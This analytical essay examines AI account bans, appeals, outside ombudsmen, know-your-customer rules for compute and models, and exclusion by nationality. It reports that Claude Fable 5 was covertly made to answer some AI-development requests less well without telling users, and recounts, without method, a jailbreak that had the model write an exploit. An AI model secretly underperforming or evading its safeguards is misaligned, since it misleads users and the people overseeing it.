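A warning before a ban lets an honest user explain or stop before losing anything. But on its content moderation page, OpenAI says only that it "may notify" users of the details and reasons, and that it "may reassess" a decision after an appeal. Applicants for trusted access don't get impartial review either, because support staff can't override a failed verification.

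### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with one restriction that applied without notice to the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage of the system card about requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure for training them. For these requests, Anthropic had introduced "interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness", so Fable would still answer, but less well.

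*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic argued that using safeguards to enforce its ban on building competing models avoided helping the developers most willing to break its terms. For cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, Fable openly switched users to a weaker model.

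The restriction depended on what a user asked for, not on an account's score, but a score that secretly lowered the quality of an account's answers would cause the same problem. If the monitor mistook a student's harmless project for frontier development, she would get subtly worse code, spend a week looking for the bug and conclude that she is bad at programming. She wouldn't appeal because she wouldn't know about the restriction, so Anthropic would never learn that its monitor was wrong, and the mistake wouldn't appear in the appeal figures.

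Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though in a 319-page document. The public could learn from the disclosure that some answers would be deliberately weakened, but users could not learn from it whether their own answers were affected.

Researchers and developers, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety, objected within hours. The next day Anthropic told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible. By 11 June it had updated its *System Card* (2026). In the chat apps, a request that triggers the safeguard now goes to an Opus model, and the user learns which model answered. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason and a category, unless they have chosen automatic switching. When Anthropic later trained a stricter security classifier for Fable 5, it again promised to notify users whose requests were blocked.

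Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new safeguards. Notice did not make the classifier more accurate, but affected users could at least try another model or complain.

OpenAI's extra caution with higher-risk Astra accounts is a milder version of the same problem. A user can see a refusal but may not know whether other people would have got an answer.

### Whether reasons help abusers

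Companies have a serious argument for withholding the reasons for a ban. If they tell a criminal exactly how they caught him, he will avoid the same mistake next time. A distillation operation, for example, could use explanations of its bans to design better fake accounts.

Keeping the reason for a ban secret confuses an honest person with one account more than it confuses a large operation. Suppose one of ten traits, such as a payment card or a style of prompt, causes a ban. An operator with thousands of accounts can change five of the traits in half of them and see which half survives. By repeating this, he can find the trait in at most four rounds without any explanation. Ines has only one account, so she can learn almost nothing from her ban.

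The example leaves out that a company can base bans on combinations of traits and delay them for weeks, which makes such experiments much harder. Giving detailed reasons for a ban would remove that protection. It would also help a lone criminal who lacks the resources to experiment.

Most of the benefit to an honest user comes from much less detail. A company could tell Ines:

> We suspended your account because several requests on Thursday appeared to involve writing ransomware.

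If a ban notice named the suspected misuse, such as ransomware, a user banned by mistake would know what to explain and what evidence to send. A criminal would learn that the company had noticed his ransomware, which he could have worked out from the ban. The notice wouldn't reveal the threshold or the wording that set off the monitor. US lenders already give people the main factors behind a low score without the formula, and Anthropic returns categories to API developers, which shows that an AI company can do the same for single requests.

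The category of reason given in a notice has to be specific enough for the user to contest. "Violation of our usage policy" is too vague, because the policy covers everything from spam to weapons. "Linked to an account we banned" would help someone whom the company has mistaken for a banned user, but not someone who shares an office with one. An appeal can fix a bad rule only if the reviewer is allowed to question the rule as well as correct mistakes about the facts.

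Even notice of a suspension should sometimes be delayed. If the police are investigating a planned attack, for example, the notice could warn the suspect. That justifies a delay in a few cases, with a set date for reviewing the delay, but not a general policy of silence.

### What a human reviewer can add

Anthropic could afford to review appeals by hand. If each of its 398,000 appeals took 15 minutes, reviewing them would take about 100,000 hours over six months, or roughly 110 full-time staff. That is a small expense for a company that took in $33.2 billion in nine months. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans in advance would take more than 3,000 people, who would mostly be confirming that accounts were fake. The third *Mathews* factor therefore supports human review after a ban, and review beforehand for long-standing or business accounts.

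A human reviewer helps only if he sees something the monitor didn't. Human reviewers looked at Mark's case, and it still ended badly. The reviewer of Ines's appeal should get her contract as well as her conversations, and should not see her score until he has formed a view. He should know enough about security to recognise defensive work. He also needs permission to reverse the decision and enough time to do so.

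Anthropic lets some flagged users appeal by verifying their identity, but this does little to settle a dispute about what someone did. Reviewers also work for the company that imposed the ban, so they may be reluctant to overrule colleagues, especially if the company blames them when a restored user causes harm but not when an innocent user stays banned.

### An outside ombudsman

An outside reviewer would be more independent, and the DSA has already created some for social media. The largest published test of how they handle suspended accounts is Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre reviews disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest free for users, but it does not cover AI services.

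By March 2026 the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but had been able to decide fewer than 150 of them on the evidence. It overturned 35% of those suspensions. In most of the undecided disputes, the platform failed to provide the content behind the suspension. The centre then issues a "default decision" in the user's favour, but the platform doesn't have to follow it. Many users wrote in to complain.

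The 35% is not an error rate either, because these users chose to complain and the platforms chose which evidence to provide. It does suggest that outside reviewers can find mistakes when they have evidence to review. In one case, the centre found that a Romanian TikTok user's post was not hate speech, and TikTok followed its recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike from the account.

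An ombudsman for AI accounts would need stronger powers than the centre has. The centre asks platforms for the last piece of content that broke the rules, which suits a ban for one hateful post but not a score that builds up over time. Ines's last flagged request could look harmless even if her requests over the whole week looked alarming. The ombudsman would have to see the relevant part of her record, how it affected her score and any links to other accounts. According to the centre, some platforms already wrongly argue that suspensions for repeated violations are outside its remit.

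This access would create new risks because the conversations could contain a client's secrets or dangerous biological information. The staff would need suitable expertise and security, and users would have to consent to the disclosure. The ombudsman could keep thresholds confidential while checking that the company applied them correctly, much as a European regulator or court can examine a trade secret in a dispute about a credit score.

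The centre would also be too slow for Ines, because it takes 65 days on average to decide a case, and her hospital would have found someone else by then. She would do better with a quick internal appeal, and an ombudsman for the cases the internal appeal gets wrong. Companies could agree in advance to follow the ombudsman's decisions, with an exception for accounts that pose an immediate danger. They could also let the ombudsman examine a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

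## Know-your-customer rules and the proposals to apply them to AI

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules apply when a person first asks for an account. Banks have worked under them for decades, and researchers and officials have proposed similar rules for AI. The rules require banks to do much more than check passports, and much of that additional work is risk scoring. KYC can still look like a fairer alternative to risk scoring because anyone can understand a passport check. OpenAI presented KYC as an example of "clear, objective criteria".

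### What a bank has to do

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists the duties of US banks. The table applies them to Tomás, who wants an account for his spice import firm.

| Step | What the bank does | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the customer | Records the firm's name and address | Identity |
| Verify | Checks the details against documents and registers | Identity |
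| Find the real owners | Works out which people own or control the firm | Identity |
| Rate the risk | Considers where the firm trades and how it gets paid | Risk |
| Monitor | Compares payments with what it expected | Risk |
| Report suspicion | Tells the government about payments that look criminal | Risk |

The real owner, or *beneficial owner*, is a person who has substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly. If a holding company owns half of Tomás's firm and his aunt owns 60% of the holding company, she indirectly owns 30% of the firm, so the bank has to identify her as well. If five friends own 20% each, none of them reaches 25%, so the bank has to identify only whoever controls the firm.

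The risk rating works much like the score on Ines's account. Suppose the bank gives 3 points for trade with a country on an international list of places with weak safeguards against money laundering, 2 for handling a lot of cash and 1 for being a new customer. At 5 points it applies *enhanced due diligence*, which means asking more questions and monitoring the account more closely. Tomás gets 6 points, although he has done nothing suspicious.

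The bank then monitors Tomás's account. If it expected deposits of $8,000 a month and $60,000 arrives, it may report him to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. It doesn't need proof of a crime, and the law forbids it to tell him about the report. He therefore gets less notice than Ines did when her answers slowed down.

An AI company that adopted all of these KYC measures would still be scoring its users, but it would have some information about them before their first message. People who compare KYC with trust scores are usually comparing identity checks with conduct monitoring, and banks do both.

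### Egan and Heim's scheme for computing power

Egan and Heim want the US government to impose KYC on compute providers, the companies that rent out the computing power needed to train AI models. Most of these are cloud companies. When Egan and Heim wrote, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them through the cloud, and providers had no duty to verify who was renting. A KYC scheme would also let the government see who was training the most powerful models.

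The scheme would apply only above a threshold, measured in the total number of calculations a customer's chips perform. Egan and Heim suggest starting at roughly the number used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Providers could calculate the total from their bills, because they charge by the chip-hour. If the threshold were 2 × 10²⁵ operations and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, a customer with 10,000 chips would reach it after about 58 days. Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come on days 29 and 46, so that the provider could finish its checks in time. If the checks were still unfinished when the customer reached the threshold, the provider would cut off access.

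The customer would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners to the provider, and describe in general terms how it planned to use the computing power. The provider would verify the identities, keep records and look for large changes in use. It would report a customer to a new unit in the Commerce Department only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. The government could then order the provider to pause or stop the service. Since the provider would have to check that a customer was a real legal entity, the scheme might also stop an AI system that had escaped human control from renting chips.

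Some entries in the proposed profile are specific, such as being on a US sanctions list. Others are associations, such as a senior manager's current affiliation with a research institution in a "country of concern". Such an affiliation is weak evidence about a company, just as working in a virology laboratory is weak evidence about a person. Relying on it does less harm here because the company is reported to an official, who can investigate, rather than automatically refused.

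Providers would not have to look at a customer's code or data. This protects trade secrets but makes the customer's stated purpose hard to check, as Egan and Heim acknowledge. They hope that the way a customer's chips are connected will help show whether the customer is training or running a model.

A customer could stay below the threshold by splitting a project among several providers. Bank customers similarly split cash transactions to avoid the reports banks had to file on those above $10,000, and Congress made this "structuring" a crime. To detect split projects, providers would need to share customer information, which competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Shell companies could also help customers evade the scheme. Egan and Heim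 expected a new US register of company owners to help from 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

The scheme covers training, so it would not have affected Ines, who only used a finished model. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that this leaves a growing gap. An ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one system may take only 10²⁴ in another that compensates by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. The second system's developer could stay far below the threshold.

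### The Commerce Department's rule for cloud providers

The US government has tried to introduce a broader version. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) connects this order with the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers linked to Russia broke into government networks. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement to report the training of large models. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) sets out the department's plan for both requirements.

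Under the proposed rule, cloud providers would record every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, but would have to verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A foreign hacker would therefore have reason to claim to be American. The department recognized this problem and asked for comments on whether the information collected would be enough to tell foreign customers from others.

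Each provider could choose its own methods, as long as they led to a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The provider would also have to plan for honest customers who failed the check and give them some form of redress. OpenAI offers less redress to individuals who apply for trusted access.

Providers would have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce could also make providers restrict or close the accounts of a particular foreign person, or of people in a country that was the source of many attacks. A country-wide order would restrict or close people's accounts because of what others in their country had done, though the Secretary would first have to consider the effect on legitimate business.

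The rule offered providers an exemption from identifying their customers if they had a good enough programme for deterring abuse. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, wanted the department to promote such programmes before imposing any identity rules. ITIF, a think tank, agreed with the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but thought that flaws in the proposal would make it ineffective.

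The rule seems to have stalled without being finalized. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The entry draws on a March 2025 copy of the rule. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* recorded no progress after the comment period closed in April 2024. Biden's order, on which the AI reports depended, has been revoked.

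Commerce has instead acted through export controls. In January 2025 it introduced a "Know Your Customer" vetting form as part of a rule on the making and packaging of advanced chips, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a licence to export advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's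 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Data centres will now have to find out who ultimately owns their large customers, as banks do. But the rule doesn't require them to identify the people who use the chips or assess how dangerous their work is. A Chinese-owned weather forecasting company counts towards the threshold just as a weapons laboratory does.

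### Verifying the people who use a model

Someone who wants to misuse a finished model doesn't need to rent thousands of chips. Ansari points out that KYC is harder to apply to model access than to compute, because compute providers deal with large customers who commit to long jobs, while a model receives a huge number of small requests, many of them from software.

The most developed proposal for model access concerns AI tools that design proteins or predict their structure. Feldman, Feldman and Antón (2026) set out a three-tier framework in *Frontiers in Microbiology*, modelled on the rules against money laundering:

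- A research institution vets its own researchers and vouches for them.
- The tool's host compares the proteins it produces with known sequences and predicts what they might do.
- The host monitors each user for behaviour that doesn't fit their declared research.

Only the institution's vetting is an identity check. The monitoring is close to a conduct score, but it also compares what users do with the purpose they declared. Suppose a chemist says that she designs enzymes to break down plastic. If she starts designing proteins that resemble toxins, the host has a reason to ask why. A colleague who declared research on antivenoms could make the same designs without arousing suspicion. A declaration would have helped Ines, because a week of ransomware questions is what one would expect from someone a hospital had hired to study ransomware.

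A criminal could declare a false purpose, so the framework depends heavily on institutions vetting people carefully. The authors think filters are poorly suited to biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. Their own screening of outputs has the same weakness, which makes vetting and monitoring more important. They argue that the framework needs no new law and could start immediately. OpenAI already does something similar in its biology programme, where it checks institutions and reviews their planned work.

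### Bills and laws

None of the main US bills on frontier AI appears to require companies to verify their users. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The main duties in the original FRONTIER Act, as listed by Ripon Advance, include independent audits and incident reports but no checks on users (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

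Safety campaigners have not made user verification a priority either. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for binding safety standards, independent evaluations and protection for state laws, but not for user verification (ARI, 2026). A regulator with the power to block a model might still require identity checks as a condition of release, but that would be the regulator's choice.

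The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Ansari, this threshold creates no duties that depend on how people later use the model. China comes closer to requiring KYC. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require services that generate text, images or sound to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number, before letting them publish. This makes published content easier to trace, but the rules don't restrict dangerous abilities to users who pass a stricter check.

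### The argument for KYC

The case for making AI companies identify their users rests on four claims:

1. A few services control the most dangerous abilities.
2. Dangerous users avoid identifying themselves.
3. Identified users are easier to deter or punish.
4. The checks cost everyone else little.

The claim about a few services is easiest to defend for computing power. In 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, according to Allison and Triolo. For models, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) raises a serious objection, which is that users can make a weaker model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work. In one of the paper's examples, a small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family matched OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers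 had it generate many solutions and combine them. Someone who can get what they need from such a model does not have to go through an identity check.

These comparisons come from benchmarks, and a technique that helps with a mathematics problem may help less with a cyberattack. Like the case for bans, the claim is strongest for abilities that only the newest models have. It also depends on all the leading companies checking their customers, because dangerous users can go to any that doesn't. This is an argument for a legal requirement over voluntary schemes.

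If dangerous users avoid identification, a check can help even when nobody examines what they want to do. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000,000 accounts are dangerous. If a check turns away 60 of the dangerous users and 2% of the harmless ones, the share of dangerous users falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 24,500. But dangerous users may use fake identities instead. Cloud companies objecting to the Commerce rule argued that sophisticated attackers would easily fool them this way, The Record reported. If false documents let 90 of the 100 dangerous users through, the share falls only to about 1 in 10,900. Someone planning a first offence might also pass with a real passport.

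Identification makes punishment more likely by helping the police find the user. The chance of punishment is roughly

chance of detection × chance of finding the user × chance of conviction

If the chances of detecting misuse, then finding the user, then convicting them are 50%, 20% and 60%, a criminal has a 6% chance of punishment. If an identity check raises the chance of finding the user to 80%, the chance of punishment rises to 24%. This could deter an ordinary fraudster. It would do little to deter a hostile government's hacker, whose chance of conviction is close to zero, or someone who expects to die in an attack. Knowing a user's name also doesn't help the company detect misuse.

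A verified name could also make a ban harder to evade. If OpenAI had verified the Tumbler Ridge attacker's identity on both her accounts, it could have connected them when she opened the second.

None of this depends on identity revealing intent, and identity reveals very little about intent, as Ines's passport shows. But a company that wants to decide whom to let in, and not just whom to pursue afterwards, needs to know what people plan to do, and it often has to take their word for it. Allison and Triolo expected even cloud companies to rely on customers to report their own safety tests and past security breaches.

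The burden on everyone else depends on how many people have to be checked. Egan and Heim's scheme would affect a handful of companies with budgets of tens of millions of dollars, which have already given their banks much of the same information. If a chatbot with 100 million users required a five-minute check of each one, the checks would take users more than eight million hours in total. They could also be expensive for companies. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022, though KYC is only part of that.

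The harm to privacy is harder to measure and probably more important. A user may ask a chatbot about an illness, a divorce or a plan to report their employer, and a verified account connects those questions to a legal name. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users more than monitoring a training run does. Governments may also find new uses for identity data. American Banker's *Experts celebrate White House reversal on bank citizenship EO* describes a plan to have US banks collect customers' citizenship information. Anisha Steephen, a former Treasury adviser, called it "immigration enforcement outsourced to private financial institutions". The White House backed down, but once companies have verified their users' identities, a government needs only to issue a new order to use that data for another purpose.

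A group of French experts warned President Macron that American plans for cloud KYC threatened privacy and trade secrets, and might strengthen US dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere.

The argument is therefore strongest when the check applies to few people and controls access to something they can't easily get elsewhere, such as 10,000 advanced chips or a model that writes working exploits. It is a weak reason to identify everyone who uses a model for ordinary tasks, such as getting help with an essay.

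### What KYC adds to a conduct score

Ines can find out in advance which documents an identity check requires, but not how many risky requests will slow down her account. The company has a good reason to keep that number secret, since an attacker who knew it could stay below it. Identity criteria can usually be public, because knowing that a check requires a passport doesn't get an attacker a false one. People can still plan around some of these criteria, as the five friends who each own 20% of a company show. Publishing a bank's risk-rating rules would be riskier, because customers who knew how the points worked could arrange their affairs to avoid them.

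KYC also lets a provider decide whether to trust a user before granting access. A conduct score depends on what the user has already done, and Ines didn't reach 20 points until Friday. A criminal who opens a new account starts at zero, and if the first answer he gets is a working exploit, the score may rise too late to matter. Checking in advance matters less for spam, which does little harm until there is a lot of it.

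Finally, KYC gives the company someone to hold responsible. A conduct score belongs to an account, which may be stolen or shared by a reseller's customers. A verified account should lead back to a person, a company's owners or an institution that vouched for the user. When KYC is a legal duty, a regulator can also hold the company responsible. Egan and Heim write that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. AI companies that check users voluntarily face no such penalty for doing it badly. But even under a voluntary scheme, if the hospital had vouched for Ines, the AI company could have phoned it on Friday to ask whether she was supposed to be working on ransomware.

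## What identity checks catch and whom they exclude

Researchers have tested know-your-customer (KYC) rules in practice, as others have tested police risk lists. Most of the evidence on whom the checks catch comes from finance. For AI, there is more evidence on whom they exclude than on whom they catch, including a June 2026 US order that required Anthropic to sort its users by nationality.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

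A shell company does no business of its own and exists mainly to hold money or property. If nobody has recorded its real owner, police can trace a bribe to the company but no further. International standards therefore call on the firms that set up companies to identify the owner, usually from a certified copy of a passport.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) tested whether firms do this in *Global Shell Games*. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company with as much confidentiality as possible, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in more than 180 countries. They randomly varied what the emails said. In the basic version, the client came from a low-risk country such as Norway. In others, he worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Some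 emails mentioned the international standards, and others offered extra money for confidentiality.

Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that did not ask for any identification at all. A criminal needs only one firm that doesn't ask for proper identification, and if each firm that replies has an independent 48% chance of being one, someone who gets three replies has an 86% chance of finding at least one.

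The terrorism profile got fewer replies and fewer offers of an anonymous company, so some firms noticed an obvious danger. The procurement official also got fewer replies, but the firms that answered him were less likely to demand certified documents than those that answered the low-risk client. Mentioning the rules made no difference, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Offering extra money made firms much less likely to ask for certified documents.

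The researchers also calculated that a client would have to approach, on average, about 25 firms in tax havens to get an offer of an untraceable company, but only about 8 in rich countries. Tax havens had faced years of international pressure to reform, which suggests that outside enforcement matters more than a country's wealth.

The experiment could have made firms look either worse or better than they are. The researchers didn't buy the companies, so a firm that asked for no identification by email might have required a passport before completing the sale, and a firm that did ask for a passport might have accepted a forged one. A firm's silence is also ambiguous. A firm that ignores a suspicious email has screened out the client with little effort, but it would ignore an honest procurement official in the same way, without telling him why.

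KYC checks have failed outside finance too. In a 2024 test of companies that sell synthetic DNA, most filled an order that their screening should have stopped.

AI companies could test their identity checks by hiring people to apply for trusted access under invented identities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published such a test. It would be especially useful for tiers that accept only organisations, because a criminal could buy a shell company and apply through it.

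### How much criminal money the rules catch

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that authorities recover about $3 billion of roughly $3 trillion in criminal income a year, or 0.1%. He put the cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules at about $300 billion, a hundred times the amount recovered.

The 0.1% figure is very rough because nobody knows how much criminals earn. Europol, the European police agency, estimated in *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) that EU countries confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits. Even if the higher figure is right, criminals keep about 99% of their profits.

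Defenders of the rules reply that these figures leave out deterrence. If the rules deterred all crime, authorities would recover nothing, and the rules would be a total failure by Pol's measure. On his figures, the rules would have to prevent another $297 billion of criminal income to match their cost, or about 9% of what criminals would otherwise earn, which is not absurd. The break-even point could be lower, because a dollar of criminal income can cause far more than a dollar of harm.

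Nobody has measured this deterrence well, but the price of laundering gives some idea of it. If KYC made laundering difficult, launderers could charge a lot. US officials have reported that Chinese networks launder drug money for a fee of 1% or 2%, well below what traffickers used to pay. A fee that low is unlikely to deter anyone from dealing drugs.

Reports of suspicious payments also look ineffective at first. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that EU authorities investigated only about 10% of them further. In the United States, banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in fiscal year 2023.

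A financial institution's report that goes unused at first may become useful later. IRS criminal investigators say that more than four in five of the cases they recommend for prosecution involve someone who already appears in such reports. This figure includes routine reports of large cash payments, and it doesn't show that a report started a case or changed its outcome. But it suggests that investigators mainly use the reports to look up people they already suspect.

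Such an archive also holds millions of reports on people who did nothing wrong. Banks have a reason to keep adding to it, because a regulator can fine them for failing to report a criminal but is unlikely to fine them for reporting too many honest customers. Takáts (2011) showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that large fines can make reports less informative, because banks report so many customers that the real suspects become hard to identify. An AI company under pressure to report dangerous users to the police could respond the same way.

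### Banks that drop whole groups

Banks can also protect themselves by refusing customers. Ending service to a whole group because some of its members seem risky is called *de-risking*.

Suppose a shop that sends migrants' wages to Somalia earns its bank $2,000 a year, and the enhanced checks on the shop cost $3,000. The bank loses $1,000 a year even if the shop is honest. It will probably close the account, and every other bank with similar costs will probably refuse to open one. The owner can't prevent this by proving her innocence, because a bank would still have to pay to check the proof.

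The best measurements of exclusion concern banks' dealings with each other. A small country's bank usually sends money abroad through a larger foreign bank, called a correspondent bank. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020) found in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. Correspondent banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and weak controls on illicit money. Some of the withdrawal probably reflected concerns about profit rather than crime, but the two are hard to separate when the cost of checks makes a customer unprofitable.

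The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, has said that banks should judge risk case by case instead of cutting off whole classes of customers, but its standards make such judgements expensive. People who lose their accounts may turn to cash or informal brokers, and nobody monitors those payments.

An AI company has the same incentive to refuse people who are expensive to check. If reviewing an independent researcher's application costs $100 and her subscription brings in $20 a month, accepting only organisations is cheaper. Checking whether an emigrant has left an unsupported country might take an hour of staff time, and the company can avoid that expense by refusing everyone who holds that country's passport.

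### The order against foreign nationals

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable had been public for three days. Mythos was a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners.

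The government was worried about a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the finding was minor but complied with the government's order the same day. The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

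Two days later, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

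Anthropic had been checking identities since April, but that was little help because it had checked only a minority of users and not every accepted document shows nationality. An American driving licence, for instance, doesn't prove that its holder is a citizen.

Many people also use models without an account. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that companies build models into sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents. Under US export rules, giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology can count as an export even if she works in Chicago. A company might therefore need to know the nationality of everyone behind a request to the model, even a request its software sends automatically. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government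 that security teams depend on people who are not US citizens and that a broad restriction could split those teams and make them slower to fix flaws.

Nationality also predicts danger poorly. Suppose foreign nationals hold 700,000 of a company's 1,000,000 accounts, including 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. A foreign user is then almost four times as likely to be dangerous as an American, but the chance is only about 1 in 7,800. Excluding foreigners would shut out 699,910 harmless people to stop 90 dangerous ones, and would leave ten dangerous Americans with access. By the rule used earlier for bans, the exclusion is justified only if a dangerous user would do at least 7,800 times as much harm as a harmless one suffers from losing access. This calculation assumes that no dangerous foreigner borrows an American's account.

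The shutdown probably prevented little harm. Anthropic found that less capable models could spot the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company had a strong incentive to reach this conclusion, but anyone with those models can check it if the flaws become public.

The parties settled the dispute with a new classifier that applies to all users, regardless of nationality. Anthropic trained it to block the reported technique, which it does in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, so programmers of every nationality share a smaller burden.

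RUSI, a British defence think tank, sees the order as part of a wider shift in which national security officials decide who may use advanced AI. Its paper *Gatekeeping the Frontier* asks who sets access tiers, on what published criteria, and what people who are denied access can do about it. In June, foreign users had no say and were not individually accused of anything. RUSI also expects such restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models, which the US government cannot switch off by order.

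### Russian passports

In October some Claude users complained that Anthropic had banned them because they were Russian. The complaints fell into two groups, which raise different questions.

From 1 October, people in Russia began reporting blocked accounts, and Anthropic's emails to them referred to suspicious signals, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). One user had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so these users had broken a published rule about location, even if the company had long accepted their money.

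The second group had left Russia. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Anthropic asked him to verify his identity and suspended him as soon as he uploaded his Russian passport, two days after charging him for his subscription. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar bans. One published a letter saying that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had confirmed them. The letter did not identify the violation. Another user appealed without success.

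Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason for the suspensions, and it had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published them. Its policy on supported regions mentioned location, not citizenship. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone led to the suspensions.

The timing of bans after a passport upload suggests that nationality played a part, but doesn't prove it. If Anthropic asks people to verify when their accounts show signs of use from Russia, such as an old login or a Russian payment card, most of the Russians it checks would have those signs, and a ban could be due to the passport, the signs or both. People who passed the check also had less reason to post about it. Anthropic could find out by comparing users with similar login histories and different passports.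 If 2% of the New Zealanders and 60% of the Russians failed, nationality would be hard to rule out as a cause.

Some users passed identity checks with Chinese passports, according to Meduza, which suggests there is no simple ban on them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that one user passed a review on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November, while others kept their access. A new policy took effect on 12 November. It excludes people and businesses located in unsupported regions, as well as companies elsewhere whose controlling owners are in those regions.

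Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the rule about companies by arguing that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or work with intelligence services, wherever those companies operate. This is better than most arguments from association because it explains how the connection could cause harm, but it is weaker for an individual who has emigrated. China's intelligence law obliges citizens as well as organisations to cooperate, but a government has less hold over a person who has settled abroad than over a subsidiary whose parent company it can punish.

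A passport is also the wrong document for a rule about residence, because it shows citizenship. The man in New Zealand could have shown where he lived with his visa or a lease. If the rule really is about location, Anthropic could ask for those documents before it bans anyone.

### People without the right papers

Identity checks also exclude people by accident. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Many of them are children, and many others are probably not trying to use an advanced AI model. AI companies will more often exclude people who have a document that the check doesn't accept.

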